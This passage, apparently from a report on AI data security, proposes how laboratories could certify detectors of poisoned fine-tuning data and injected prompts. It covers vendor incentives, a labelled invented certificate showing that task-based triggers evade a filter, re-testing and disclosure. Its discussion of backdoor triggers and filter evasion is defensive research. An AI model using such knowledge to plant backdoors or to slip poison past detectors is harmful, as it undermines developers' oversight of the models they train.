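In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman blames lax checks. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust, so if both can pass, the dubious shop has more reason to apply. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

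TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion and called its own process rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures don't contradict Edelman's, because a certifier can turn away some applicants and still approve too many bad ones. Better reasons for caution about the study are that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and that TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy, so a site could meet them and still be untrustworthy in other ways. Many visitors would not have known this, just as a buyer might take a management certificate as proof that a filter works.

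### When the vendor pays and picks the laboratory

Edelman (2006) points out that a certifier who is paid for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant. Laboratories have a similar incentive to approve products if vendors can choose among them, since a laboratory known for finding flaws may lose customers to a more lenient one.

Vendors can also keep trying. Suppose a weak detector has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If the vendor pays five laboratories for independent tests and publishes only a pass, its chance of getting one is

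1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Some certification schemes officially approve laboratories, which sets a minimum standard but has little force if no laboratory ever loses its approval. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, included peer assessment in its draft scheme for Common Criteria certificates. AMTSO requires testers to treat all products equally, whoever commissioned the test, and allows them to include a product against the vendor's wishes. Testing without the vendor's consent works for software anyone can buy, but the vendor of a hosted detector could close the tester's account.

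The researchers who broke the payment terminals proposed a stronger remedy. Certification bodies would pay outsiders who found flaws in a certified product $10,000 or $100,000 for each one, depending on the level of the certificate, so a careless approval would cost the certification body money.

For poison detectors, the certification body could collect the vendor's fee and assign a laboratory itself. It could also register every certification attempt before testing starts and list earlier failures on the certificate. These two rules would remove most of the benefit of shopping around for a laboratory, though the certification body would still depend on vendors for its income.

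### What does not carry over to poisoned data

A laboratory that makes a silicone mask knows the mask is fake, but poisoned data is often harder to label. A glowing review may be propaganda or a sincere opinion, and the number lists used in subliminal learning may contain nothing for a detector to find. One solution is to define poison by its effect and include an attack in the test only if it changes a model trained on it.

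Text is also much easier to vary than a mask. A tester needs materials and several hours to make another mask, whereas a language model can write thousands of new versions of a poisoned document in that time. The boundaries between species are less clear too, because a trigger can combine a topic, a style and a rare word in any proportion, while a fingerprint recipe specifies a material and a method. Reporting results by attack family is still better than reporting one average, as long as nobody treats the list of families as complete.

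The biggest difference is the delay before harm appears. An identity check accepts or rejects an impostor within seconds, so the laboratory soon knows whether the attack worked. Poison has an effect only after someone trains a model on it, so the laboratory has to train models and name them on the certificate. A certification scheme might sensibly start with detectors of indirect prompt injection, because the tester can see at once whether the agent followed the injected instructions.

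The delay helps the defender in one way. Someone trying to fool a face check can adjust the attack after each rejection, but someone who plants text on a website may wait months to learn whether it worked, unless they can practise on their own copy of the detector.

### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for Millrace 3.2, an invented filter for fine-tuning examples bought from contractors. All the results are invented. The requirement is also hypothetical, and has three parts:

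- In each certified attack family, the 95% upper limit on the share of attacks that still work after filtering is at most 15%.
- The 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is at most 0.5%.
- No attack rated Basic succeeds in the red-team test.

| Entry | What the certificate states |
|---|---|
| Product | Millrace 3.2, with a hash covering its code, weights, threshold, word lists and instructions to its language-model judge |
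| Parties | The vendor, the certification body, and the laboratory that the certification body chose; one earlier attempt, which failed |
| Data | English question-and-answer examples of up to 500 words, checked one at a time before fine-tuning |
| Operating point | Threshold 0.82, which flagged 30 of 10,000 clean examples (0.3%, interval 0–0.41%) |
| Threat model | A contributor who supplies at most 100 of 10,000 examples and has a copy of the filter, but gets no help from the vendor |
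| Models trained | One named open model with 8 billion parameters |
| Attack potential tested | 8 points (Basic): ten experts worked separately for two weeks each, and none succeeded (interval 0–26%) |
| Known weakness | An eleventh expert succeeded after two months (13 points, Enhanced-Basic) |
| Exclusions | Task triggers, preferences hidden in harmless-looking answers, other languages, source code, pre-training data, retrieved documents, and backdoors planted by the vendor |
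| Validity | 1 March to 31 August 2027 |
| Re-test if | The hashed files change, or someone publishes a new kind of attack on this type of data |
| Withdraw if | An attack of 9 points or less succeeds and the vendor does not fix it within 30 days, or the tested product was a golden sample |

For each attack family, the laboratory built 60 attacks that worked when it trained the model on unfiltered data. It then ran the filter and retrained the model.

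| Attack family | Poisoned examples flagged | Attacks that still worked | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-word trigger | 99% | 0 of 60 | 0–4.9% | Certified |
| Writing style as trigger | 94% | 3 of 60 | 0–12.4% | Certified |
| Ordinary task as trigger | 8% | 54 of 60 | 0–96% | Not certified |

The intervals in both tables run from zero to the 95% upper limit. They assume independent attacks, so the laboratory would need to vary the author, trigger and planted behaviour. The table also shows the failed family, which an overall average would have hidden. A certificate that listed only the two passes would have left buyers to guess how the detector did on that family.

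The red-team result is less certain than the two passes in the table because it rests on only ten campaigns. To lower its upper limit from 26% to 10%, the laboratory would need 29 campaigns in total, all of them failed, which would take 58 weeks of expert work. A certification body might accept the wider interval because of the cost, but it should print the interval next to the result.

The eleventh campaign is included because a certificate should also mention attacks slightly beyond the level it covers. Otherwise, a buyer might assume that the detector would also withstand a more patient attacker. Sweden's defence procurement agency FMV, whose certification body evaluates products under Common Criteria, follows this practice in *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, which asks evaluators to report known weaknesses that take the next higher category of attack potential to exploit.

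The specimen is optimistic, because in the adaptive tests of four published detectors, an automated attacker typically needed only a few dozen queries to get its first prompt injection through. Filters for fine-tuning data might do better, but nobody has published a similar test of them.

### Expiry and re-testing

Six months is a judgement, since no study has measured how quickly results for poison detectors go out of date. Attack tools are improving fast, so the evidence for a certificate that lasted several years would probably be out of date before the certificate expired. FMV already require a new search for vulnerabilities if more than 30 days pass between the last search and the final report. At the three higher levels of Common Criteria testing, evaluators also have to search conference papers and university theses. A laboratory for poison detectors would need to search them too,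 because researchers publish most new attacks there.

A full re-test every six months could cost more than a small vendor earns. The Millrace test needed 360 training runs for the table of attack families and at least 20 weeks of expert work. A cheaper model is the European standard EN 17640, under which evaluators plan their work to fit a fixed amount of time. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the standard covers penetration testing and a way to calculate attack potential. A two-week re-test could focus on new attacks and the family with the weakest passing result.

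Updates are harder to handle. If every change to a word list voids the certificate, a vendor may delay an urgent fix to avoid losing it. But if the vendor may change anything, the hash is useless. For filters like Millrace that judge each example separately, a scheme could waive the full re-test for new rules that only add flags. Such a rule can't let through an example that the old version caught, but it can raise the false-positive rate, so the vendor would re-run the 10,000 clean examples and publish the result with the new hash. Any change to the weights or the threshold would still need a full re-test.

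### What should the laboratory publish?

Publishing the results for each attack family would help attackers as well as buyers. Anyone who read the Millrace certificate would know to use an ordinary task as the trigger. But an attacker with a copy of the filter could find this out in an afternoon, while most buyers have neither the poisoned data nor the staff to test it. Withholding the result would therefore mainly keep buyers from knowing about the weakness.

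The argument is different for the attacks themselves, because a working set of poisoned examples saves an attacker the effort of finding one and so lowers the attack potential needed against everybody who uses that version. The laboratory could publish the number of attacks, how it built them and their success rates, but keep the texts secret. It would also keep the test set sequestered, as the TrojAI testers did, so that the vendor couldn't train on it.

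Secrecy makes it harder to challenge a wrong result. AMTSO recommends using samples that the tester can give to vendors to check, or can at least support with adequate evidence. A laboratory could give the vendor a random tenth of the attacks after the test and replace those attacks before the next one. It could show the rest to a second laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. Disputes over whether an item is poison would be fairly easy to settle, because the laboratory would have saved the models it trained with and without the filter.

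When someone finds a serious flaw in a certified detector, the vendor should have a limited time to fix it. Drimer and colleagues told the banks and manufacturers about the terminal flaws more than three months before publication. They saw no sign of immediate improvement in the replies and concluded that only public pressure seemed to work. They also argued that criminals already used tampered terminals, so secrecy mainly hurt bank customers trying to prove fraud. A certification scheme could set a deadline, such as 90 days, after which it publishes the kind of attack and its score even if the vendor has not fixed the flaw. It should tell the detector's customers sooner, so that they can add another check or stop using data from unknown contributors while they wait for a fix.
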